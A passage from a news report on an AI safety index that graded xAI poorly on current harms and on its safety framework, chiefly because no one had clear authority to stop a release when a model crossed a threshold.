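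Some of that fall had little to do with risk management policies. The Institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use. The panel also failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors. xAI didn't return the Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

On safety frameworks alone, xAI got a D, slightly better than the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework. Reviewers found some of xAI's threat modelling useful. They mainly objected that nobody at xAI had clear authority to act when a model crossed a threshold, and that no advisory, audit or oversight body could step in, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

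The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel did not see the framework that took effect at the end of the month. The framework probably would not have answered the objection, because its governance section is only a few lines long and doesn't name a person or committee with the power to stop a release.
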